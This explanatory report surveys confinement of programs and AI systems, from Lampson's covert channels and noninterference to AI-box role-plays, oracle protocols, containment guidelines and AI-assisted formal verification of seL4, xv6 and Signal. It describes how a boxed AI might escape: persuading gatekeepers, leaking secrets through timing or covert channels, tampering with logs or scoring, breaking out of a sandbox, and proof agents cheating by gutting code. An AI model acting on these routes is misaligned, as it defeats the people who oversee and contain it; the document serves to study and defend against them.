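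The theorem doesn't show that it is impossible to check whether a prompt breaks the policy, which is what a guardrail needs to do. A guardrail doesn't need to compute the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. The proof even assumes a program that can recognize forbidden prompts, because its search goes through them one by one. A filter that blocks every prompt would also be a finite guardrail that no forbidden prompt could pass, although it would be useless.

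Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists in principle for any exact policy, but it would be far too large to build. One case in the proof also concerns a false statement, which a checker is right not to verify.

The practical warning has better support than the theorem. Vassilev points out that human language is ambiguous, researchers have recorded many successful attacks, and no organization could test every prompt. The proof contains no instructions for attackers. NIST recommends that organizations keep looking for weaknesses in their systems, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims for practical security, where new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

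## Whether a confined system can be kept from leaking or influencing

A guardrail that checks programs before they run cannot classify every program correctly. Engineers can instead let an untrusted program run and control what comes out of it. They then don't need to predict what the program will do, but must know every route by which it could affect anything outside.

### Lampson's confinement problem

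Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program on a shared computer. For example, a firm using a stranger's payroll program could point to the wrong figures if the program miscalculated pay, but it would probably never know if the program secretly passed the salaries to its author. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

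Lampson wanted a method that could confine any program, whatever its author had put in it, even if some legitimate programs stopped working when confined.

Lampson listed ways for data to escape and sorted them into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read. The payroll program could save the salaries in its author's directory, or create a temporary file that the author checks before it disappears.
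- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The author gets a copy, so the amount charged could encode a salary. A standard form of bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels are things that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer, which other users can notice.

Storage channels are easy to overlook. Many operating systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. This rule is meant to protect files, but it also lets one program signal a second by making a file busy, which the second program can detect.

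Random noise slows a channel but doesn't close it. Suppose the receiver misreads 40 percent of the signals. Each signal still carries about 0.03 bits by Shannon's formula, so sending a 256-bit key takes roughly 8,800 signals. Lampson noted that information can get through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the computer, however small.

The simplest remedy is to erase the program's memory after each use and forbid it to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, because the ban would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can also leak information. He proposed that the customer trust the operating system and decide in advance everything the program's author could observe, including the bill and the program's use of the machine. The operating system would enforce those decisions, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding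 unnecessary disk operations. But its designers would first have to find every channel, and Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition of security that doesn't require a list of channels. Suppose secret users and public users share a computer. The system has noninterference if, for any sequence of commands, deleting the secret users' commands and running the rest would not change anything the public users see.

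Suppose a disk has 100 blocks and a secret user fills 70 of them. A public user who asks for 40 blocks gets the message "disk full". The request would have succeeded without the secret user's commands, so the design fails the test, even if nobody had thought of an error message as a channel. If the designer reserves 50 blocks for each group, the answer to a public request depends only on what public users have stored, so the design passes. However, it sometimes refuses requests while the other half of the disk is empty.

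An engineer can't try every sequence of commands, but three facts about single steps are enough for a proof. Two states of the computer are "alike" if the public users' part is identical in both.

1. In two states that are alike, public users see the same outputs.
2. A secret user's command always leaves the computer in a state that is alike to the one before.
3. If a public user gives the same command in two states that are alike, the resulting states are alike.

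The run with the secret commands and the run without them start in the same state, so they stay alike at every step, and the public users see the same results in both.

Such a proof rules out every leak inside the model, however small, whether through files, locks, error messages or bills. It holds against secret programs of any ingenuity and computing power. But it covers only the outputs that the model includes. An engineer who leaves the clock out of the model can prove noninterference for a computer that leaks through timing. The 1982 definition also assumes a machine that makes no random choices. For a machine that does, the proof has to compare probabilities. If a secret changes the probability of a "disk full" error from 10 to 90 percent, it leaks, even though the error may or may not appear in either case.

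According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, noninterference has been quite successful as a foundation for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. Applied strictly, though, it would forbid many useful systems. A login screen that shows "wrong password" reveals something about the password, and an encrypted message on a public line depends on the secret text. Later versions therefore let information pass through a named component, such as an encryption device. The proof then shows that no information bypasses the device, but not that the device releases only what it should.

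### One bit per second

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 response to Lampson concluded that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". One idea was to give each program a clock that advances only with its own activity, so that it can't notice other programs slowing it down. It was unclear whether this could work, since users also have a sense of time outside the computer.

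Lampson had already suggested an easier alternative: accept some leakage and limit its rate. The US Department of Defense adopted this approach in its 1985 criteria for computers that handle classified information. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of those criteria, classifies both storage and timing channels as covert. It calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

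A leak of one bit per second adds up to 31.5 million bits in a year, or about 3.9 million characters of plain text, which is somewhat longer than *War and Peace*.

| Rate | Status in the 1985 criteria | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Data leaked in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | Record use above this rate | 43 minutes | 0.4 megabytes |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable below this rate in most settings | 4 minutes | 3.9 megabytes |
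| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 3 seconds | 394 megabytes |

Whether a leak rate is tolerable depends on the size of the secret. At 1 bit per second, a program would need about 250,000 years to leak a one-terabyte file, but it could leak a 256-bit key to that file in about four minutes.

Limiting the total number of bits a confined program can leak also limits an adversary's chance of guessing a secret, even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. If the program can send at most k bits, the recipient can receive at most 2ᵏ different messages and can prepare one best guess for each. The chance of guessing the secret in one try is therefore at most 2ᵏ times what it was before. Three leaked bits raise the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. After 100 leaked bits, the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key is at most 1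 in 2¹⁵⁶, which is still negligible.

### Yudkowsky's box experiments

Writers on AI safety have proposed confining AI systems that might be more intelligent than the people who run them. They call this boxing or containment. Lampson's customer worried that data would reach an outsider, and people who box an AI system also worry that its answers will change what they do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that such a system could persuade people to let it out of any box because "Humans are not secure". When people told him that nothing it said could persuade them, he offered to test this in a role-play. He would play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and the other person would play a gatekeeper who could let it out. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

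He won both games, in March and July 2002. He later played three more for higher stakes, won one and lost two, and then stopped. Under the rules he wrote down after the second game, the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if it is voluntary. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Both players keep the conversation secret.

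Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were not a random sample, because his policy was to play people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Even if they had been, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Because he kept his arguments secret, nobody else can judge whether they would work on a trained operator. In the first two games the gatekeepers had little to lose, and a real operator might be more careful. But a real system could use methods that the rules excluded, such as tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous blueprint, and it might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

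The AI box games refute the claim that nobody could be persuaded by text alone to let a confined AI out. Other people have repeated the result, as in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but no one has measured how often trained staff would give in.

### The person who reads the answers

A stronger argument doesn't depend on how persuasive the system is:

1. People can learn something from a system only if what it shows them depends on what it calculates. If they would see the same thing whatever it calculated, the system would have noninterference with them, and a printed card could replace it.
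2. The output is useful only if someone acts differently because of it.
3. The system therefore affects the world through that person.
4. A boundary around everything the system can directly influence has to include the person as well as the computer. The person's actions then cross the boundary into the world.
5. A proof that the system can do no harm outside the boundary would have to cover how the person might respond to every possible output.

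The first four steps follow almost entirely from the definitions. They don't need the assumptions about unrestricted programs used to prove that containment is incomputable, and they apply even to a machine with flawless hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a system that lets no information out "is impossible, or at least pointless". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI confinement for years, concludes that boxing is unlikely to work.

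The argument shows that a useful system must have some influence, but not that it must be large. Step 5 is also less demanding if the person can respond in only a few ways. For example, a laboratory can write down exactly what its staff will do after a "yes" or a "no", whereas nobody can predict how an operator would react to every possible essay.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, safer than a system that acts on its own, but warned that it could still manipulate its users through bribery, blackmail or a show of goodwill. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol that he hoped "might delay" the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. He ranked forms of communication by how much information they carry. In one strict form, the system answers a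 few yes-or-no questions, and a secure process shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, to keep the system from using them to manipulate people.

Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. If people have decided in advance how they will respond to each sequence, the system can only select one of 1,024 courses of action, however intelligent it is. But the number of outcomes doesn't limit how bad the worst one is. If engineers ask whether a cracked dam is safe to fill, a single false "yes" could flood a valley. If the operators plan to release the system when all ten answers are "yes", it can get out by answering "yes" ten times.

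The limit gives a guarantee when every outcome on the list is acceptable. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 compounds that its staff already know how to handle safely, and they ask the system which one to test next against a disease. Ten bits can name any of them. A malicious system could waste a test on a useless compound or steer the staff away from a good one, but it couldn't make them produce a new poison. The guarantee holds whatever the system's aims or intelligence.

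A weaker guarantee is possible when nobody can check every outcome. Suppose a confined system gives its staff ten yes-or-no answers, and that if the staff followed the same procedure with answers from coin tosses, the chance of a disaster would be at most 1 in a billion. That chance is an average over 1,024 equally likely sequences of answers, so even if the system picks the worst sequence, the chance is at most 1,024 in a billion, or about 1 in a million. Each further answer doubles the number of sequences. With 30 answers there are more than a billion, so the bound no longer rules out a disaster.

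Ten yes-or-no answers are limited to 1,024 possible sequences, or ten bits, only if the system has no other output. If it may also decline to answer, ten questions allow 59,049 sequences. If each "yes" or "no" can arrive in any of 60 seconds, ten answers can carry about 69 bits. The staff can remove this covert channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explain how safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is safe alone, but the combined 10-bit message might not be. A single oracle that cares about more than its next reward could also send a dangerous message in pieces over several questions.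 Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking each partial answer and giving the oracle its full reward for it before asking the next question. But people often can't check half an answer, and there is no accepted way to calculate the length of the shortest dangerous message.

Mathematics is better suited to this method. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) studies oracles that only do mathematics. If staff state a theorem and ask a system to prove it, a small, separate program can check the proof and report only whether it is valid. The staff don't have to trust the system that found the proof, because a false theorem can get through only if the checker is faulty. They still have to avoid reading the proof itself, since a long proof could contain a message.

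### Rewarding an answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers but tries to remove the motive for manipulation by rewarding the oracle only for answers nobody will see. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off before anyone reads its answer.

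An oracle's reward has to make honest answers its best policy. One suitable rule subtracts the square of the error. If the oracle thinks a share price is equally likely to be $4 or $8, it loses 4 points by answering $6, whichever price is right. If it answers $4, it loses nothing half the time and 16 points the other half, an average of 8. Its best answer is the average of the prices it expects, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

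Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the profit became 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned to predict the profits for the unseen case almost perfectly. But for a company whose profit would have been 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the actual profit to 7.8. The oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer, so its answers are most useful when reading them has little effect on the outcome.

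The design works only if the system pursues exactly the reward its builders intended and cannot tamper with the scoring machine. A system with any other aim could write anything, at any length. A strict limit on answers doesn't depend on these assumptions, so it protects against a much wider class of adversaries.

### Running the system in encrypted form

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With the general's one-time pad, for example, adding 1 to the encrypted order adds 1 to the order itself, even if the person doing the addition can't read the order. In 2009 Craig Gentry published a method that allows any number of additions and multiplications, which is enough for any calculation.

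In 2017, Andrew Trask showed how to train an encrypted neural network whose predictions are also encrypted. A person with the secret key can choose which predictions to decrypt, and when. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes how this kind of encryption could be used to box an entire AI system.

Computing on encrypted data deals well with several of Lampson's channels. In the usual schemes, the computer carries out the same operations whatever the encrypted numbers are, so its running time and power use reveal nothing about them. An accomplice who intercepted the output couldn't read a message hidden in it without breaking the encryption. The protection is computational, however, and most such schemes rely on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, the type that Anthropic's theoretical quantum attack of November 2026 concerns. Computing on encrypted data is also far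 slower than ordinary computation.

Encryption does not protect the key holder from answers that could mislead them. Once they decrypt an answer, they read the same words they would have read without encryption.

### What containment costs

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) classifies containment methods by how much they burden their users. It uses "AGI" to mean a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) gives examples of containment methods.

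| Grade | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Similar to using a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes that restrict what a program can reach |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Specialized hardware, independent supervision in real time, no memory of the researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, homomorphic encryption, a data center in a very inaccessible place |

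Only heavy containment offers any hope of a theoretical guarantee. Babcock and colleagues expected that developers would rarely accept it, because rivals that didn't use it would overtake them.

They used a video game to show why lighter measures might fail even without hostile intent. A system trained only to get the highest score in *Super Mario Brothers* would have reason to explore the game's bugs, since human players have used them to skip levels and run their own code. The game stores the score in a field that can't hold a number above 2³¹ − 1. If the surrounding software could record a larger one, the system would have reason to break out of the game and then out of the program that runs it, at which point it would be running its own code on a server.

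The 2016 paper argues that disconnecting the server from the internet is not enough. Staff may create connections to get around a technical problem, and a computer gives off radio signals that vary with what it calculates. Isolation also doesn't stop the system from altering the logs that researchers use to judge it. The paper therefore also recommends records that the system can't change, tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously, and a complete reset after each test. The reset serves the same purpose as Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory.

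No single product met these requirements. Babcock and colleagues report in their guidelines that every major sandboxing or virtual-machine product they checked had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They recommend several dissimilar layers, with alarms in the outer ones. If three layers each had a one-in-ten chance of failing independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. Independence is doubtful against a capable attacker, because the skill that defeats one layer may help defeat the next. Several AI models got past restrictions on them in 2026.

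The guidelines also depart from Kerckhoffs's principle, which tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Babcock and colleagues argue that hiding the design from a contained AI is more feasible than keeping secrets about a system in public use, because the AI's developers choose everything it learns from. The withheld material would include personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the hardware. Developers train today's large language models on vast amounts of public text, which includes a great deal of this material. Withholding information about people also conflicts with the safety goal of teaching a system what people value, because the information it needs to learn their values could also help it manipulate them.

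Turchin (2021) also treats confinement as one defense among several, organized in levels like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. Babcock and colleagues want containment for the period when developers are testing a system and don't yet know whether they can trust it, not as a long-term solution. They point out in their 2016 paper that even then, testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

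## Machine-checked proofs of real software

A confined program is held in mostly by other software, and Babcock and colleagues found recent critical flaws in every major product they checked. Formal verification can rule out many such flaws. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program may do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program never does anything else. Until recently, verifying even a small program took experts years. In 2026, AI models wrote such proofs for widely used software in weeks.

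### Covering every possible input

Suppose a client reads a record from a server in pieces. The client asks for some number of bytes, and the server sends that many and remembers where it stopped. If the client asks for more than remains and the program doesn't check, the server may send whatever lies next to the record in memory. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed passwords and private keys on many websites in 2014, came from a missing check on a length that the client supplied.

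Let *size* be the length of the record, *pos* the place where the server stopped, and *len* the number of bytes requested. The specification is that the server sends the next *len* bytes, or all the remaining ones if there are fewer, moves *pos* forward by the number sent, and reads nothing outside the record. This program meets it:

1. Set *left* to *size* − *pos*.
2. If *len* is greater than *left*, set *len* to *left*.
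3. Send *len* bytes, starting at *pos*.
4. Add *len* to *pos*.

If *len* is a 64-bit number, the client can send about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different requests. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years and cover only one size and one position.

A proof treats *len* as an unknown number. If *pos* is between 0 and *size*, as it is at the start, when *pos* is 0, then *left* is not negative. After step 2, *len* is at most *left*, because the step lowers any larger value to *left*. The server therefore stops reading at *pos* + *len*, which is at most *pos* + *left*, and that equals *size*. The new position is also at most *size*, so the same reasoning applies to every later request.

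No step depends on how the client picked the number. An attacker of any intelligence, with any amount of computing power, still has to send some number, and the proof covers every possible number. Unlike the limit on guessing a PIN, this guarantee doesn't leave even a small chance of failure, provided the computer carries out the four steps as written.

A proof has to use the computer's arithmetic, which differs from ordinary arithmetic. A programmer might replace the first two steps with a rule that rejects any request for which *pos* + *len* is greater than *size*. This rule would be safe in ordinary arithmetic, but a 64-bit sum starts again from 0 when it passes 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *pos* is 10 and *len* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the computer gets 9, accepts the request and starts copying far beyond the record. Anyone who tried to prove the rule safe would get stuck at the addition and find the mistake.

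People write machine-checked proofs in languages such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. A small program called the proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the author. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the author has to find a proof for only one program.

### Refinement

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. The specification may leave choices open. For example, if it lets a busy server send fewer bytes than the client requested, a program that always sends the full number still refines it.

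Refinement lets people reason about a short specification in place of a long program. If the specification allows no reads outside the record, the program never makes one. Engineers can also prove refinement in stages, from the specification to the source code and from the source code to the machine code that the processor runs.

A program can meet its specification and still leak secrets. Suppose the specification lets a server send either 10 or 20 bytes. A program that sends 10 when a secret digit is 0 and 20 when it is 1 obeys the specification but reveals the digit. To prove that a program keeps secrets, engineers need a specification that leaves open no choice an outsider could notice. The developers of seL4, the best-known verified operating system kernel, had to remove such choices from their specification before they could prove confidentiality.

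### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that they contain thousands of faults, based on the usual rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Heiser's group in Sydney built the seL4 kernel, which has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It leaves file storage, networking and device drivers to separate programs and keeps those programs apart. A program can use a piece of memory or contact another program only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable token for that particular use.

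The group has proved several properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's C code does only what the specification allows |
| Binary correctness | The compiled machine code behaves as the proof assumes the C code does |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without permission |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with another program's use of resources |
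| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn another's information without permission |

Functional correctness rules out crashes, memory errors and many other common bugs in the kernel, but it doesn't stop one program from reading another's files if the specification allows it. The last three properties address that danger. The group proved them about the specification, and refinement carries them down to the code. Confidentiality is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. Availability depends on an unusual design in which the kernel has no memory of its own to hand out. A program that wants the kernel to store something has to supply the memory from its own share, so it can't use up anyone else's.

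Binary correctness removes the need to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. Each time someone compiles the kernel, separate tools prove that the compiler's output matches the C code.

The group has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but has not proved every property on each. In March 2026, Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which are widely used, to be finished by mid-year. For Intel processors, the group had not yet proved the security properties or binary correctness.

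Heiser lists several assumptions and gaps:

- The proof takes for granted that a small amount of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct.
- It assumes that the processor follows its manual. Radiation, overclocking or an attack that flips bits by reading memory too often could break this assumption.
- The manual doesn't specify how long each instruction takes, so the proof cannot exclude leaks through timing.
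- The proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core.
- They do not yet cover a newer version that also controls how much processor time each program gets. Heiser expected that proof in 2027.

Someone also has to set up the system properly. The integrity theorem does not guarantee that two programs are isolated from each other if an engineer has given each permission to write to the other's memory. For some versions of the kernel, the developers provide a verified program that reads a description of the intended permissions and applies them when the computer starts.

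### What the seL4 proof cost

The group finished the proof of functional correctness in 2009. The proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, and took 11 person-years, or about 20 including the general tools the group built along the way. The group's proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. This discouraged anyone from verifying something as large as Linux.

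Changes to the kernel also took a lot of work. *BODHI* (2026) cites an improvement to how programs on seL4 communicate, which altered less than 5 percent of the kernel's code but required about one person-year of changes to the specification and proofs.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. At one to three bugs per thousand lines, the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code would normally contain 10 to 30 bugs. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code and assumption, including the kernel's startup code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler. These are the project's own figures, but careful programming alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the same team wrote both the verified and unverified code.

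### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional attackers to test such software in a program that began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to a 2016 report in *Quanta Magazine*, attackers could easily have taken it over at the start of the project. Engineers then rebuilt its software in separate partitions, which seL4 kept apart on the mission computer.

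In the summer of 2015, the attackers spent six weeks with the helicopter. They already controlled part of its computer system. The engineers had assumed an enemy might capture software with a minor job, such as running the camera. The attackers tried to get from there to the flight controls and failed.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and colleagues described the flight in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

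The proof had already ruled out an escape through a flaw in the kernel's verified code. The tests were useful because they could have exposed a false assumption or a badly chosen permission. One team's six weeks of failed attacks are weak evidence about what a far more capable attacker could find in those unproved parts. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that avoid the kernel, such as jamming the helicopter's radio.

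### An operating system in 102 days

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that they verified its kernel in 102 days, including the time needed to build their method. AI agents running Claude Code helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. The researchers planned the approach and designed the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper. They didn't have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

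In some ways the result goes further than the proofs about seL4. It covers a multicore computer, the startup code, the assembly code and sudden power failures, and it applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. The main theorem describes what a user can see. For example, if someone types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and had to fix them before the proof could succeed. They also found a bug in the official mathematical description of RISC-V processors, on which their theorem relies.

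The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will respond. An operating system that never printed anything would satisfy it, so the researchers also ran xv6 to check that it responds. They have not proved that one program's secrets cannot leak to another.

The theorem even covers programs that nobody has verified. A user can run one in a sandbox, where it can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open to it. It can still print anything on the screen until the next restart. The guarantee is machine-checked and holds however capable the program is, provided the hardware behaves as modeled, but it doesn't stop the program from influencing a person through on-screen text, as Yudkowsky did in his box experiments.

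### Signal's encryption code

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents based on its Gemini models. Over four weeks, DeepMind's researchers used it to verify libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They verified the compiled code for 64-bit Arm processors, not the source code.

The project had three main stages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and operating system behave. People and agents then wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography, and the agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind the protocol. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the machine code meets the specifications. They flagged about 1 percent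 of the codebase for people to review.

The theorems cover secrecy, authentication and recovery after an attacker briefly takes over a device. To test whether the method could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the library. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved the code insecure in both cases. This is a useful check on the specifications, because the faulty versions could also satisfy a specification that is too weak.

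Libnanews' *Signal* describes the proof's limits. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the specifications and describe the machine. The proof takes the lowest-level cryptographic components as given, so it depends on the same unproven assumptions they do. It also doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, where a malicious programmer could add code that copies messages before the library encrypts them.

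DeepMind has not disclosed what the work cost. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the project faster.

### 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, tried to cover many programs with less human work. Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. The two companies turned these tests into theorems, as Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain:

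1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash if it uses memory improperly.
2. Software automatically writes the specification. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program must finish normally.
3. An AI agent running Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the repaired version.

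An agent could cheat at the last step by rewriting the library to do almost nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the companies penalized code changes and recorded each one for review.

The method produced proofs for 239 entry points (the places where a test starts) in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report in Russian, mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random testing is unlikely to find a bug like that.

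Anthropic says the guarantees extend only to the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof. The programs run one task at a time in a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers don't use RISC-V processors, and the proofs don't cover the machine code those devices run.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

| Project | Code | Proof | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 11 person-years |
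| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| Signal library (2026) | Compiled machine code | About 6.5 million lines | 4 weeks |
| SymCrypt (2026) | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines | About a week for each further algorithm, plus a few days of review |

The times are not directly comparable, since they leave out the cost of running the AI models and the projects proved different things. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, including its version of ML-KEM. They had once needed about six months for a single component of ML-KEM. They attribute the speedup to both better tools and AI, and don't try to separate the effects.

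Coding agents can also reuse old proofs. CompCert, a verified C compiler, originally took about six person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents working in parallel ported it to Lean in six weeks, though translating a finished proof is easier than finding one.

### What to prove

Making proofs easier to produce leaves people with the harder job of deciding what to prove. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a faulty version of the program that reads a record. Its check compares *len* with *size*, the length of the whole record, instead of the number of bytes left to read. The test opens a record, reads from it once and closes it. On that read *pos* is 0, so the whole record is left and the check works. An agent could therefore prove that the test never crashes for any input up to 64 megabytes.

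But clients may read a record in pieces. If a record has 64 bytes and a client asks for 40 twice, the second request starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The theorem is true, but it covers only one way of using the library, so it doesn't rule out this dangerous bug.

Lim and colleagues propose tests that turn their input into any legal sequence of requests. The tests must exclude illegal sequences, such as reading from a record after closing it, because the resulting crash would be the client's fault. The group has published such tests for 29 libraries and invited others to attempt the proofs, which are harder because a sequence can have any length.

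An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much depends on choosing the right property. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. In one method, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and all 21 when the researchers supplied them.

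DeepMind's researchers had a similar experience with Signal, where "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Human experts reviewed each specification. Several new companies hope to verify ordinary software with AI. But Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that they too must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

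A specification can be checked in several ways, though none is complete. Ho and colleagues copy the official cryptographic standard into Lean almost line by line, so that a reader can compare the two. They run the result on the standard's published test values and prove facts that ought to follow from it, for example that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. These checks would catch most copying mistakes, but not omissions in the standard itself. For instance, the theorems about SymCrypt do not rule out timing leaks, which Microsoft looks for with separate tests.

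### The dispute over proving programs correct

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on the whole idea of verifying software. Lipton is the computer scientist who showed that one team's security formula was true of any function. The three argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere. They thought nobody would ever do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a computer a 300-line specification and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and they saw no reason for the programmer to feel reassured. They also argued that real programs change constantly, and that a proof of one version gives little assurance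 about the next.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, had called an earlier version of the article a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Leslie Lamport objected that an election can't decide whether a theorem follows from its axioms.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a machine behaves. He concluded that no proof could guarantee a running program's performance, even in theory. In an angry joint letter to the journal, ten verification researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a position nobody held. They said they had always known their proofs were about mathematical models.

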